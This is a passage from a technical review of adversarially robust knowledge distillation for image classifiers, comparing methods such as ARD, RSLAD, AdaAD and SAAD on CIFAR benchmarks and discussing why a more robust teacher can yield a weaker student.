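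This is the gradient masking that made defensive distillation fail. If a two-class network trained at a temperature of 30 gives the correct class a probability of 0.88, the correct logit must exceed the other by 60. At a temperature of 1, the wrong class then has a probability of about $10^{-26}$, and the input gradient shrinks in proportion. Setting the temperature back to 30 returns that probability to 0.12 and gives the attack a usable gradient. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 482 on average in a network defensively distilled at a temperature of 100, compared with 5.8 in an undistilled network. They also found that varying the temperature from 1 to 100 had no effect on how far their stronger attack had to move an image (the correlation was −0.05).

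It is less clear that the artefact explains the original result. Vaishnavi and colleagues trained both the teacher and the student at a temperature of 30, which would have inflated the teacher's own logits. If a teacher's logits are of ordinary size, a student that matches the teacher ends up with ordinary logits too, because distillation at 30 divides both networks' logits by 30. Goldblum and colleagues say they trained their teachers with the standard recipes for adversarial training and TRADES, which involve no temperature. They also distilled the ResNet-18 into MobileNetV2 at a temperature of 1, where this inflation cannot occur, and the student still had 35.44% robust accuracy against PGD. So for that teacher, most of the measured robustness does not depend on the temperature. AutoAttack might still lower the figure, and the results with WideResNet teachers already show that clean-image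 distillation is unreliable.

### ARD: the teacher's clean label for a perturbed image

Adversarially robust distillation (ARD), the main method of Goldblum and colleagues, keeps the soft label and changes the student's input. Write $S$ and $T$ for the output probabilities of student and teacher, $\tau$ for the temperature, $x'$ for the perturbed image and $D$ for the KL divergence between two outputs. The loss is

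$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ARD}} = \alpha\,\tau^2\,D\left(S^{\tau}(x'),\,T^{\tau}(x)\right) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\left(S(x),\,y\right)$$

At each training step, PGD searches for the $x'$ within the budget that most raises the student's cross-entropy with the true label. The student is then trained to match, on $x'$, the teacher's probabilities for the clean image. The teacher runs only on clean images, so its logits can be computed once and stored.

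On CIFAR-10, with the adversarially trained ResNet-18 as teacher, ARD raised the MobileNetV2 student's robust accuracy from 38.21% to 50.22%. This was above both the teacher's own 44.46% and the 46.90% that MobileNetV2 reached through adversarial training without a teacher. ARD also worked with the teachers for which clean-image distillation had failed. The student of the TRADES WideResNet rose from 21.69% to 50.42%, and it still had 49.98% against 1,000 steps of PGD, so a longer attack found few extra adversarial examples. On CIFAR-100, with a weight of 7% on the true labels, ARD reached 27.64%, compared with 1.30% for clean-image distillation and 22.80% for adversarial training.

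Goldblum and colleagues also tried several variants of the loss. Using the teacher's output on the perturbed image, $T(x')$, as the target lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Adding a term that matched soft labels on clean images raised clean accuracy slightly but sharply reduced robustness. Using the KL divergence in the inner maximisation lowered clean accuracy without making the student more robust. Later researchers used versions of all three changes and reported gains, so the effect of each depends on the rest of the loss.

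*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends ARD beyond robustness measured by attacks to certified training, which aims for networks whose predictions can be proved constant within the perturbation budget.

### TRADES as self-distillation

TRADES has no separate teacher, but its loss has nearly the same form as that of ARD. For a network $f$ it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}\left(f(x),\,y\right) + \lambda\,D\left(f(x'),\,f(x)\right)$$

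and the inner maximisation looks for the $x'$ that raises the second term most. In that term the network has to reproduce, on the perturbed image, a soft label that it computed itself from the clean one. Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, therefore describe TRADES as self-distillation, with the same network as teacher and student.

TRADES needs true labels because a network that gave every image the same output would reduce the second term of the TRADES loss to zero, and only the cross-entropy term rules this out. ARD can do without true labels because its separate teacher already distinguishes the classes.

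Zi and colleagues argue that TRADES outperforms plain adversarial training because it uses soft labels. In their experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training reached 45.83% accuracy against AutoAttack and TRADES reached 49.23%. ARD with a much larger TRADES teacher reached 49.19%, so the external teacher gave no improvement over the network's own soft labels. The external teacher did help with MobileNetV2, where ARD reached 48.34% and TRADES 47.17%.

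A trained network can also teach a new network with the same architecture. Goldblum and colleagues used a ResNet-18 teacher with 44.46% accuracy against PGD to train a ResNet-18 student that reached 51.21%. Huang, Chen and colleagues, in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, found a much smaller effect with AutoAttack and a better-trained teacher. Their teacher had 47.69% accuracy, and its ResNet-18 student reached 46.61% with ARD and 49.06% with RSLAD, the method of Zi and colleagues.

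### RSLAD: soft labels in every term

ARD still uses the true label to choose the perturbation. Robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD) removes it entirely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RSLAD}} = (1-\alpha)\,D\left(S(x),\,T(x)\right) + \alpha\,D\left(S(x'),\,T(x)\right)$$

In the inner maximisation, PGD searches for the perturbed image $x'$ that maximises $D(S(x'), T(x))$, the difference between the student's output on $x'$ and the teacher's soft label for the clean image $x$. The temperature is 1 throughout, and the teacher receives only clean images.

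Zi and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together on a ResNet-18 student. ARD, trained for the same 300 epochs as RSLAD, reached 49.70% against AutoAttack. Replacing only its inner loss gave 50.35%, and replacing only its outer loss gave 49.94%. Replacing both gave 51.49%, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined, but clean accuracy fell from 84.40% to 83.38%. Goldblum and colleagues had found an inner loss based on the KL divergence unhelpful, but it evidently works better when the outer loss uses the same target.

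### IAD: a weight for the teacher's reliability

A robust teacher has trained against perturbations aimed at itself. The student produces different ones, and they become harder as the student improves. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, measured the teacher's accuracy on the student's perturbed images and found that it fell over the course of distillation. Their method, introspective adversarial distillation (IAD), gives the student a second target, its own output on the clean image. In the form that Zi and colleagues use to compare it with other methods, the loss is

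$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IAD}} = w\,D\left(S^{\tau}(x'),\,T^{\tau}(x)\right) + (1-w)\,D\left(S^{\tau}(x'),\,S^{\tau}(x)\right), \qquad w = T_y(x')^{\beta}$$

Here $T_y(x')$ is the probability that the teacher assigns to the correct class on the perturbed image, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the teacher's weight falls as that probability drops. With $\beta=1$, the teacher's weight is 0.9 when it assigns the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 0.2 when it assigns 0.2. The remaining weight goes to the student's own output. The first term is the one used in ARD and the second is the one used in TRADES, so IAD's balance between the two varies from image to image. In the variant that Zhu and colleagues build directly on ARD, the teacher's term keeps its full weight and the student's own term is added to it.

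In the weighted form, the teacher processes both the clean and the perturbed image, but its output on the perturbed image only sets the weight, and the label the student copies still comes from the clean image. The teacher's mistakes on $x'$ therefore never directly enter the target of ARD or IAD, which may be why the reliability weight makes only a modest difference in the comparisons below.

### AdaAD: the teacher's label for the perturbed image

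ARD and RSLAD ask the student for the same output everywhere in the box around an image, but the teacher's own output varies there. In the two-coordinate example of the previous section, the teacher gives class $+1$ a probability of 0.88 at the clean point $(1, 0.1)$ and 0.83 at the perturbed point $(0.8, -0.1)$. ARD and RSLAD would train the student to give 0.88 at both. Huang and colleagues argue that this makes the student too smooth and costs it clean accuracy. Adaptive adversarial distillation (AdaAD) asks for 0.83 at the perturbed point instead:

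$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AdaAD}} = (1-\alpha)\,D\left(S(x),\,T(x)\right) + \alpha\,D\left(S^{\tau}(x'),\,T^{\tau}(x')\right)$$

The inner maximisation searches for the $x'$ where student and teacher disagree most, which the student may still classify correctly. Each PGD step computes gradients through the teacher as well as the student, so training with AdaAD takes much longer. Huang and colleagues set $\alpha=1$ in their experiments, which drops the clean term.

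Goldblum and colleagues found $T(x')$ to be a worse target than $T(x)$. An experiment by Lee and colleagues helps reconcile the two findings. They kept AdaAD's target but searched for $x'$ with an ordinary PGD attack on the student alone. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 student, AutoAttack accuracy dropped from 28.06% to 25.62% with one teacher and from 26.89% to 23.37% with another. The teacher's label for the perturbed image is evidently useful mainly when that image was found by searching for disagreement between the teacher and student.

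Because AdaAD doesn't require the student's output to be constant across the box, it can also train on a larger box than the attacker's. Huang and colleagues raised the training budget from 8/255 to 32/255 while still testing at 8/255. The AutoAttack accuracy of a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 rose from 50.06% to 52.86%, above its WideResNet teacher's 51.79%, and clean accuracy barely changed. With a more robust teacher, the student reached 54.23%. The other methods, which hold the label fixed across the box, fell below 60% clean and 40% robust accuracy at the larger budget. They train the student to give the same output even when each pixel value changes by an eighth of its range.

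| Method | Images the teacher sees | What the inner maximisation raises | Use of true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | no separate teacher | gap between own outputs on $x'$ and $x$ | outer loss |
| ARD | clean | student's cross-entropy with the true label | inner loss, optionally outer loss |
| RSLAD | clean | gap between $S(x')$ and $T(x)$ | none |
| IAD | clean for the label, perturbed for the weight | student's cross-entropy with the true label | inner loss and weight |
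| AdaAD | perturbed, optionally clean | gap between $S(x')$ and $T(x')$ | none |

### The methods under the same conditions

Each of these papers used its own teachers and training schedules, so their results are hard to compare. Lee and colleagues ran the methods on CIFAR-100 with the same students and teacher, a WideResNet-28-10 called BDM-AT trained on images from a diffusion model. The teacher's accuracy is 72.58% on clean images and 38.83% against AutoAttack at 8/255.

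| Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | MobileNetV2, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 55.80% | 18.86% | 21.58% |
| TRADES | 53.56% | 22.02% | 20.62% |
| ARD | 61.51% | 24.77% | 24.33% |
| IAD | 59.92% | 25.15% | 23.43% |
| RSLAD | 60.22% | 26.76% | 26.18% |
| AdaAD | 64.43% | 28.06% | 23.80% |

For ResNet-18, every distillation method beats both forms of training without a teacher, on both clean and perturbed images. AdaAD does best and closes slightly less than half the gap between plain adversarial training and the teacher. With MobileNetV2, however, it falls behind RSLAD and ARD. Using a different teacher, Huang and colleagues found that AdaAD beat RSLAD with MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100 (25.91% compared with 24.56%), so neither method is best in general.

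Gains over plain adversarial training call for more caution because the baseline varies between papers. Lee and colleagues measured 18.86% robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 without a teacher, while Zi and colleagues got 21.79% on the same dataset and Huang and colleagues 24.99%. Huang and colleagues stopped plain adversarial training early, which avoids robust overfitting, a fall in robust test accuracy late in training. Lee and colleagues repeated AdaAD with the teacher that Huang and colleagues had used, and their student reached 27.81%, about a point above the 26.74% that Huang and colleagues reported. But AdaAD's advantage over plain adversarial training was nine points in Lee and colleagues' experiments and less than two in Huang and colleagues', and most of that difference comes from the baseline.

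### Label-based methods of 2025 and 2026

*DARD* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces dice adversarial robustness distillation, which changes both the label and the attack. Its soft label is the average of the teacher's outputs on the clean and perturbed images, halfway between the targets of ARD and AdaAD. If the teacher gives the correct class 0.9 on the clean image and 0.7 on the perturbed one, the student's target for that class on the perturbed image is 0.8.

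The attack, Dice PGD, adapts a method from image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. It uses the Dice loss, which measures overlap, and weights correct and incorrect predictions differently as the search proceeds. The weights matter in segmentation because a single perturbation has to change the predictions for many pixels, but in classification each image has only one prediction. If the loss treats images separately, a positive weight rescales an image's gradient without changing its sign, and PGD uses only the sign. The weighting should then make little difference, so any gain from the attack would have to come from the Dice loss.

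Zou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 student with a ResNet-56 teacher. On CIFAR-10 the student reached 47.75% against AutoAttack, compared with 45.78% for their version of ARD and 46.63% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 23.44%, 21.54% and 20.85%. Training on clean images as well as perturbed ones raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.56% to 85.88% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy to 42.58%. Zou and colleagues did not compare their method with RSLAD, IAD or AdaAD, and Zi and colleagues had already reached 49.23% on CIFAR-10 by training a ResNet-18 with TRADES and no teacher. These results suggest that an averaged label improves on ARD with this teacher, but they don't show that it improves on the other methods.

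Other recent work studies the effect of label confidence. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) made a teacher's soft labels gradually more confident and found that the student's behaviour under attack became steadily less stable, which led to robust overfitting. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, prove that when a student cannot learn to classify certain images robustly, confident labels on those images make it memorise noise. Both results are relevant to the choice of teacher, which the next section covers.

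### How much the label contributes

*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) sums up earlier research as showing that adversarial training is the real source of robustness and that distillation is an efficient way to transfer it. Goldblum and colleagues trained the same MobileNetV2 student with and without perturbed images and with different labels, so their results can be used to roughly separate the effects of adversarial training and distillation. All figures are accuracies against 20-step PGD. The teachers are ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10 and a WideResNet for CIFAR-100.

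| Student's training images | Labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | soft, non-robust teacher | 0.0% | – |
| Clean | soft, robust teacher | 38.21% | 1.30% |
| Perturbed | true labels | 46.90% | 22.80% |
| Perturbed | soft, non-robust teacher | 44.61% | – |
| Perturbed | soft, robust teacher | 50.22% | 27.64% |

Training on perturbed images provides most of the robustness, even without a robust teacher. Replacing the true labels with robust soft labels then adds 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on CIFAR-100. The two contributions overlap, since robust labels on clean images reach 38.21% by themselves on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, robust labels provide almost no robustness without perturbed images.

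How much the teacher's soft labels add to accuracy under AutoAttack depends heavily on the baseline. ARD and plain adversarial training choose perturbations in the same way, so the difference between them comes mainly from the labels. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, Huang and colleagues measured a gain of 1.1 points from ARD, Zi and colleagues 3.9, and Lee and colleagues between 4.3 and 6.9, depending on the teacher. For MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues found that ARD with one of their two teachers was half a point worse than adversarial training. A robust teacher's labels therefore add a few points at most when the baseline is well trained.

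Those points depend on the teacher's robustness as well as the softness of its labels. Zi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the RSLAD procedure and changed only the source of the labels. Labels from a non-robust teacher gave 42.87% accuracy against AutoAttack, less than the 45.83% from plain adversarial training. Label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of the probability from the correct class to the others without a teacher, gave 47.88%, and labels from a robust teacher gave 51.49%. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run; by the end of training, the student with smoothed labels had dropped to 43.92%, while the student of the robust teacher still had 51.32%.

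## Why a more robust teacher can produce a weaker student

With soft labels, a more robust teacher often doesn't produce a more robust student, although it should if the student learns its robustness from the teacher. ResNet-18 students that copy the soft labels of RobustBench's top network, the WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues, are less robust than a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher.

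The widest comparison of teachers is in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, which Lee and Chung wrote before their 2026 theoretical paper. They distilled each of 15 RobustBench networks into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with six methods. All six match soft labels, and one adds a gradient term. The table shows nine of the teachers, each named after the first author of its paper. Student accuracy is averaged over the six methods, and the last column is defined below.

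| Teacher | Architecture | Parameters (millions) | Teacher, AutoAttack | Students, AutoAttack | Transferable samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson | WideResNet-94-16 | 366 | 73.71% | 43.17% | 19.9% |
| Wang | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 70.69% | 46.40% | 36.6% |
| Cui | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 67.73% | 48.10% | 54.0% |
| Rebuffi | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 64.20% | 50.20% | 67.7% |
| Gowal | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 63.38% | 42.05% | 14.9% |
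| Dai | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 61.55% | 41.81% | 21.8% |
| Carmon | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 59.53% | 48.50% | 64.5% |
| Chen | WideResNet-34-10 | 46 | 56.94% | 51.87% | 98.1% |
| Sehwag | ResNet-18 | 11 | 55.54% | 45.37% | 36.9% |

TRADES alone reaches 46.46% robust accuracy, and five of the 15 teachers produce students that average less than that. Across all 15, the correlation between the teacher's robust accuracy and the students' is about −0.3. Choosing a weak teacher doesn't solve the problem, because students of the least robust teacher also do worse than TRADES alone.

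### The capacity gap

Zi and colleagues had already found in 2021 that a stronger teacher could make the student less robust. They distilled six teachers into a ResNet-18 with RSLAD, their method based entirely on soft labels. The student's robustness rose as the teacher grew from a ResNet-18 to a WideResNet-34-10, then fell with a WideResNet-34-20 and a WideResNet-70-16. They called this robust saturation and argued that beyond a certain size, the teacher becomes too complex for the student to learn from.

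However, their experiment can't isolate the effect of teacher size. The four smaller teachers were trained with TRADES, and the curve turned down at the switch to the two largest, which came from another research group that used a different recipe.

The 15-teacher comparison gives direct evidence against size as the main cause. The four WideResNet-28-10 teachers in the table have the same number of parameters, but their students range from 41.81% to 48.50%. The ResNet-18 teacher has the same architecture as its student, and therefore the same size, but the student still does poorly.

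Lee and Chung removed the size difference in another way. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and saved two checkpoints, one from the epoch with the highest robust test accuracy and one from the end, after robust overfitting had set in. They then used each checkpoint as the teacher for a new ResNet-18. Distilling from the best checkpoint reduced robust overfitting in the student, while distilling from the last one made it worse. Both teachers had the same number of parameters, so something else must have made one better than the other.

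### Transferable adversarial samples

*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* looks for the difference in how the teacher responds to perturbations aimed at the student. Let $\delta_S$ be the perturbation that an attack finds against the student, and $\delta_T$ the one it finds against the teacher. An image is a transferable adversarial sample if

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x)\right) \ge \mathrm{KL}\left(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x+\delta_T)\right)$$

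An image is transferable when the student's perturbation moves the teacher's output at least as close to its output under its own attack as to its output on the clean image. The teacher may still classify the perturbed image correctly. Suppose there are two classes, and the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 0.95 on the clean image and 0.60 under its own attack. If the student's perturbation lowers the probability to 0.70, the teacher's output has a divergence of 0.32 from its clean output and 0.02 from its output under attack, so the image is transferable. If the perturbation lowers the probability only to 0.93, the divergences are 0.004 and 0.29, so the image is not transferable.

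The share of transferable samples in the training set predicts the students' average accuracy far better than the teacher's robustness does, with a correlation of about 0.94 across the 15 teachers. But the share depends on the student as well as the teacher, and the experimenters measured it with students distilled by RSLAD, so it partly describes how distillation went.

The proposed explanation is the teacher's confidence. When the student's perturbation barely changes the teacher's output, that output is usually close to the true label, so training becomes similar to adversarial training on hard labels and the student overfits its particular training set. Lee and Chung measured this by training students on random halves of CIFAR-10 and calculating how much their predictions under attack differed. This adversarial variance was 0.006 with the Chen teacher and 0.306 with the Gowal teacher.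 Robust test accuracy fell between the best and last epochs by 0.15 points with Chen and 7.01 points with Gowal. Earlier work found that mixing true labels into a good teacher's outputs steadily raises the variance. Because the rest of the teacher stayed the same, this supports a causal role for confidence.

### Weighting images by the teacher's uncertainty

With a confident teacher, there are too few transferable samples to train on those alone. In one experiment, a student trained on only the 4,839 transferable images reached 44.00% robust accuracy and 80.70% clean accuracy, compared with 44.42% and 84.28% for a student trained on all 50,000 images.

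Lee and Chung therefore keep every image and change its weight. Their method, sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD), multiplies each image's loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the student's perturbed image:

$$w_i = H\left(T(x_i+\delta_i)\right), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Entropy is zero for a completely certain prediction and about 2.30 for an even spread over ten classes. If the teacher gives one class 0.99 and divides the rest equally, the entropy, and so the weight, is 0.08. If it gives that class 0.60, the weight is 1.55, about twenty times as large. The weighted loss is the sum of a gradient term and the AdaAD loss, which uses the teacher's label for the perturbed image.

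Entropy is a convenient stand-in for transferability because it needs no separate attack on the teacher. The paper supports the choice with a bound showing that the left-hand divergence minus the right-hand one is at least $H + \ln m$, where $m$ is the smallest class probability in the teacher's output under its own attack. It acknowledges that the bound is not very informative for confident teachers and treats the weighting as a heuristic. The bound can never show that an image is strictly on the transferable side, so the case for the weighting is empirical. With ten classes, for example, $H$ is at most $\ln 10$ and $m$ is at most $1/10$, so their sum is never above zero.

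| Student, data set and teacher | TRADES, no teacher | Best earlier distillation method | SAAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, Bartoldson | 46.46% | 44.94% | 50.34% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, Gowal | 46.46% | 44.76% | 50.35% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10, Bartoldson | 46.50% | 43.57% | 49.88% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, Wang | 22.32% | 24.81% | 27.58% |

All figures are AutoAttack accuracies. The gains are much larger than the differences between most label-based methods, but SAAD also averages the student's weights over the second half of training. Weight averaging alone is known to reduce robust overfitting, so it may account for part of the gains. With a WideResNet-34-20 from the Chen family, which was already a good teacher, SAAD reached 52.69% and the best earlier method 52.55%. A suitable teacher with an ordinary loss still did better than the most robust teacher with SAAD.

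A variant called SAAD-C adds clean-image distillation, mainly on the images that SAAD gives little weight. With the Gowal teacher, it raised clean accuracy from 83.69% to 86.39% and lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 50.35% to 49.72%.

### Images that a student cannot learn robustly

Lee and Chung (2026) describe the scarcity of transferable samples as a symptom and look for its cause in particular training images. They trained 60 networks of each student architecture, using ten random seeds for each of six methods: plain adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with each of four teachers (Chen, Rebuffi, Bartoldson and Gowal). They stopped each network at its epoch of highest robust test accuracy, then attacked all 50,000 training images with ten steps of PGD.

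An image is robustly unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassify it under attack, and learnable if all 60 classify it correctly. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 5,217 images are unlearnable and 21,899 are learnable. Both sets depend on the student and the perturbation budget. Larger students have smaller unlearnable sets, and at a budget of 2/255 only 38 images are unlearnable for a ResNet-18.

Lee and Chung tested what a student gains from the unlearnable images by shuffling the labels of those images, leaving the others correct and training a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training. The network still reached almost 100% robust training accuracy on the shuffled images, and its robust test accuracy followed the same course as with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images did serious damage. The network therefore seems to have learned almost nothing from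 the correct labels of the unlearnable images that it could use on new images.

### A student that cannot represent one feature

The theory uses a simplified model of this situation with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input consists of several patches. One patch contains the signal, which is $\alpha y u$ for a learnable sample and $\alpha y v$ for an unlearnable one, where $\alpha$ is the signal strength and $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions. The other patches contain random noise perpendicular to both $u$ and $v$.

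The student is a two-layer network with a cubic activation function. Its output simplifies to

$$f(X) = \sum_r \sum_p \langle w_r, x_p \rangle^3, \qquad \langle w_r, v \rangle = 0 \ \text{ for every } r$$

The constraint on the right prevents the student's weights from ever responding to $v$. On an unlearnable sample, the signal patch contributes nothing, and the output comes entirely from the noise.

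Both teachers in the model are robust and very confident on learnable samples. The "bad" teacher also uses $v$, so it is confident on unlearnable samples as well. The "good" teacher ignores $v$ and gives each class a probability of one half on those samples. The bad teacher classifies more inputs correctly, and is called "bad" only because of its effect on this student.

The difference in outcome follows from the gradient of the distillation loss. Let $p$ be the student's probability for the correct class on the perturbed input and $q$ the teacher's on the clean one. The derivative of the loss with respect to the student's margin $yf$ is

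$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial (yf)} = p - q$$

Training then proceeds as follows:

1. At the start $p$ is about 0.5 everywhere. On learnable samples $q$ is close to 1, and all of them push the weights towards $u$. The student learns $u$ quickly.
2. Once $p$ approaches 1 on the learnable samples, their gradients vanish.
3. On an unlearnable sample the student still has $p \approx 0.5$. With the bad teacher the gradient stays near −0.5. Only the noise patches can raise the output, so the weights grow towards the noise in that particular sample until the student has memorised it.
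4. With the good teacher $q = 0.5$, the gradient is close to zero, and nothing drives the student to memorise the noise.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of steps needed to learn $u$ is proportional to $1/(\eta\,\sigma_0\,\alpha^3)$, and the number needed to memorise noise is proportional to $N/(\eta\,\sigma_0\,\sigma_n^3 d^{3/2})$. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\sigma_0$ the scale of the initial weights, $\sigma_n$ the scale of the noise, $N$ the number of samples and $d$ the dimension of a patch. The second expression includes the factor $N$ because each noise pattern occurs in only one sample, while many samples share $u$. Memorisation therefore happens late in training, as robust overfitting does.

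Memorised noise is harmful because an attacker can add the memorised pattern to the noise patches of a new image, with the sign that favours the wrong class. The student's response to this pattern then outweighs its correct response to $u$.

Lee and Chung prove two theorems about this model, which both hold with high probability. The first concerns adversarial training with true labels. If all the samples are learnable, the robust error on new learnable samples tends to zero. If a few are unlearnable, the student memorises the noise of at least one, and the robust error is at least about one half. The second theorem concerns distillation, where the error tends to zero with the good teacher and is at least about one half with the bad one. The result for the good teacher covers only a limited training time, but this is longer than the bad teacher's student takes to memorise noise.

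### How far the model resembles real training

The model's central assumption is that the student has no access to $v$, but real students are not cut off from a feature so completely. The model also assumes a good teacher whose uncertainty on unlearnable samples is exact, a bad teacher with extremely large margins, and a dimension of at least about $N^2$. The dimension condition may matter little, because Lee and Chung's simulation behaved as predicted with 200 samples and a dimension of 100, far outside the range of the theorems.

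A more serious simplification is that perturbations can change only the signal patch during training but the whole input at test time. Lee and Chung argue that a failure under such mild conditions must come from the teacher's labels. But real adversarial training also perturbs the noise and would penalise a student for responding to it. The restriction removes this penalty, which could limit memorisation, so the theorem may overstate the damage.

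In their tests on real images, Lee and Chung built training sets from the learnable CIFAR-10 images and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images grew, a ResNet-18 overfitted more both with plain adversarial training and with the Gowal teacher. With the Chen teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable even at 20%. Robust training accuracy levelled off below 100%, which suggests that the student did not fit the unlearnable images.

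They also looked at test images that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified correctly under attack at its best epoch but not at its last. These made up 10.21% of the test set. The final network still classified more than 95% of them correctly without a perturbation. It could still recognise these images but had lost the safety margin around them, as the model predicts for a student that has learned $u$ and then memorised noise.

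Changing the perturbation budget alters the size of the unlearnable set but leaves the images and architecture the same. The next table shows the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 students at each budget.

| Budget | Unlearnable images | Student of Chen | Student of Gowal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18% | 79.46% | 0.72 |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03% | 65.47% | 6.56 |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.37% | 52.34% | 11.03 |
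| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 41.85% | 13.62 |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11% | 35.31% | 12.80 |

The choice of teacher hardly matters when almost every image is learnable. A larger budget also makes the whole task harder, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the unlearnable images, but the difference nearly disappears at 2/255, as the theory predicts.

### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

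Training 60 networks just to choose a teacher would take too much compute, so Lee and Chung approximate the unlearnable set with the images that a single adversarially trained network, taken at its best epoch, misclassifies under attack. They perturb those images and calculate each candidate teacher's average entropy on them. Across 19 public CIFAR-10 teachers, this average had a correlation above 0.9 with the student's robust accuracy. The teacher's own AutoAttack accuracy had a weak or negative correlation with the student's robust accuracy.

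High entropy alone cannot make a good teacher, because a network that gave every class the same probability would have the highest entropy. The theory also requires the teacher to be confident on learnable images. Lee and Chung considered only teachers more robust than the student could become without a teacher, which excludes such networks.

The choice of teacher affected student robustness more than the choice of loss. The next table gives the final AutoAttack accuracies of ResNet-18 students trained with two teachers. One is a Gowal WideResNet-70-16, with 66.10% robust accuracy and an average entropy of 0.059. The other is the Chen WideResNet-34-20, with 57.71% robust accuracy and an average entropy of 1.882.

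| Method | Low-entropy teacher | High-entropy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% |
| AdaAD with a gradient term | 43.91% | 52.73% |

The reliability weight in IAD gives the student almost no protection here. The harmful labels are confident and correct, so the teacher keeps nearly all its influence.

Stopping early would reduce the gap without removing it. Against 20-step PGD, the students of the low-entropy teacher scored on average 12.5 points lower than the others at the end of training. At each student's best epoch, the gap was about 5.8 points. Late memorisation can explain a little over half of the final gap, and the rest was present before overfitting began.

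### Whether the two explanations agree

The two explanations are largely compatible. If the teacher uses a feature that the student lacks, a perturbation can fool the student without changing the teacher's prediction. The perturbed image is then non-transferable, and the teacher labels it confidently. Both papers identify the same teachers as good and bad, and predict that more uncertain labels will reduce overfitting.

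They disagree more about capacity. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* rejects the capacity gap as a full explanation. In the theory, capacity matters in a narrower sense, through which individual images the student can learn and how confident the teacher is on the ones it cannot. A large teacher can be harmless if it is uncertain on the images the student cannot learn, and a ResNet-18 teacher that has memorised its training set can harm a student of its own size.

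The sets of images they identify as the cause also differ in size. With the Bartoldson teacher, about 80% of training images are non-transferable, but only about 10% are unlearnable for a ResNet-18. Most non-transferable images must therefore be classified robustly by at least some ResNet-18s. According to the theory, confident labels are harmless on images the student can learn, yet SAAD reduces the weight of all low-entropy images. Reducing the weight of only the unlearnable images might keep more of the useful training signal.

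### Slack matching and teacher-favourable examples

Another proposed remedy is to stop asking the student for the teacher's exact probabilities. Yin, Xiao and colleagues, in *Adversarial Distillation Based on Slack Matching and Attribution Region Alignment*, blame the KL divergence for making the student copy its teacher too literally. Their method, SmaraAD, replaces it in the student's loss with the Spearman rank correlation, which compares only the order of the classes:

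$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of classes and $d_i$ is the difference between class $i$'s ranks in the teacher's and student's outputs. The outputs (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) and (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) have the same order, so $\rho=1$ and the student needs no correction. Ranks are not differentiable, so the method uses a smooth approximation. A second term makes the student's class activation map, a heat map of the image regions behind a prediction, resemble the teacher's.

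Yin and colleagues compared a teacher with 55.34% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one that had 59.87%. With the stronger teacher, a ResNet-18 student's accuracy fell from 51.99% to 51.41% when trained by AdaAD, but rose from 52.36% to 52.66% when trained by SmaraAD. A MobileNetV2 student showed the same pattern, falling from 50.03% to 49.53% with AdaAD and rising from 51.88% to 52.17% with SmaraAD. SmaraAD's slack matching fits Lee and Chung's theory, since a ranking does not pass on the teacher's confidence. But its gains from the stronger teacher are only about 0.3 points, and both teachers are far less robust than the Bartoldson network, which reaches 73.71%.

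An extended version, SmaraAD++, raised the ResNet-18 result with the stronger teacher to 53.40%. It gives less weight to images with uncertain predictions, whereas SAAD gives them more. The extension also adds true labels and a term for the student's agreement with itself, so the improvement doesn't show that its weighting is better than SAAD's.

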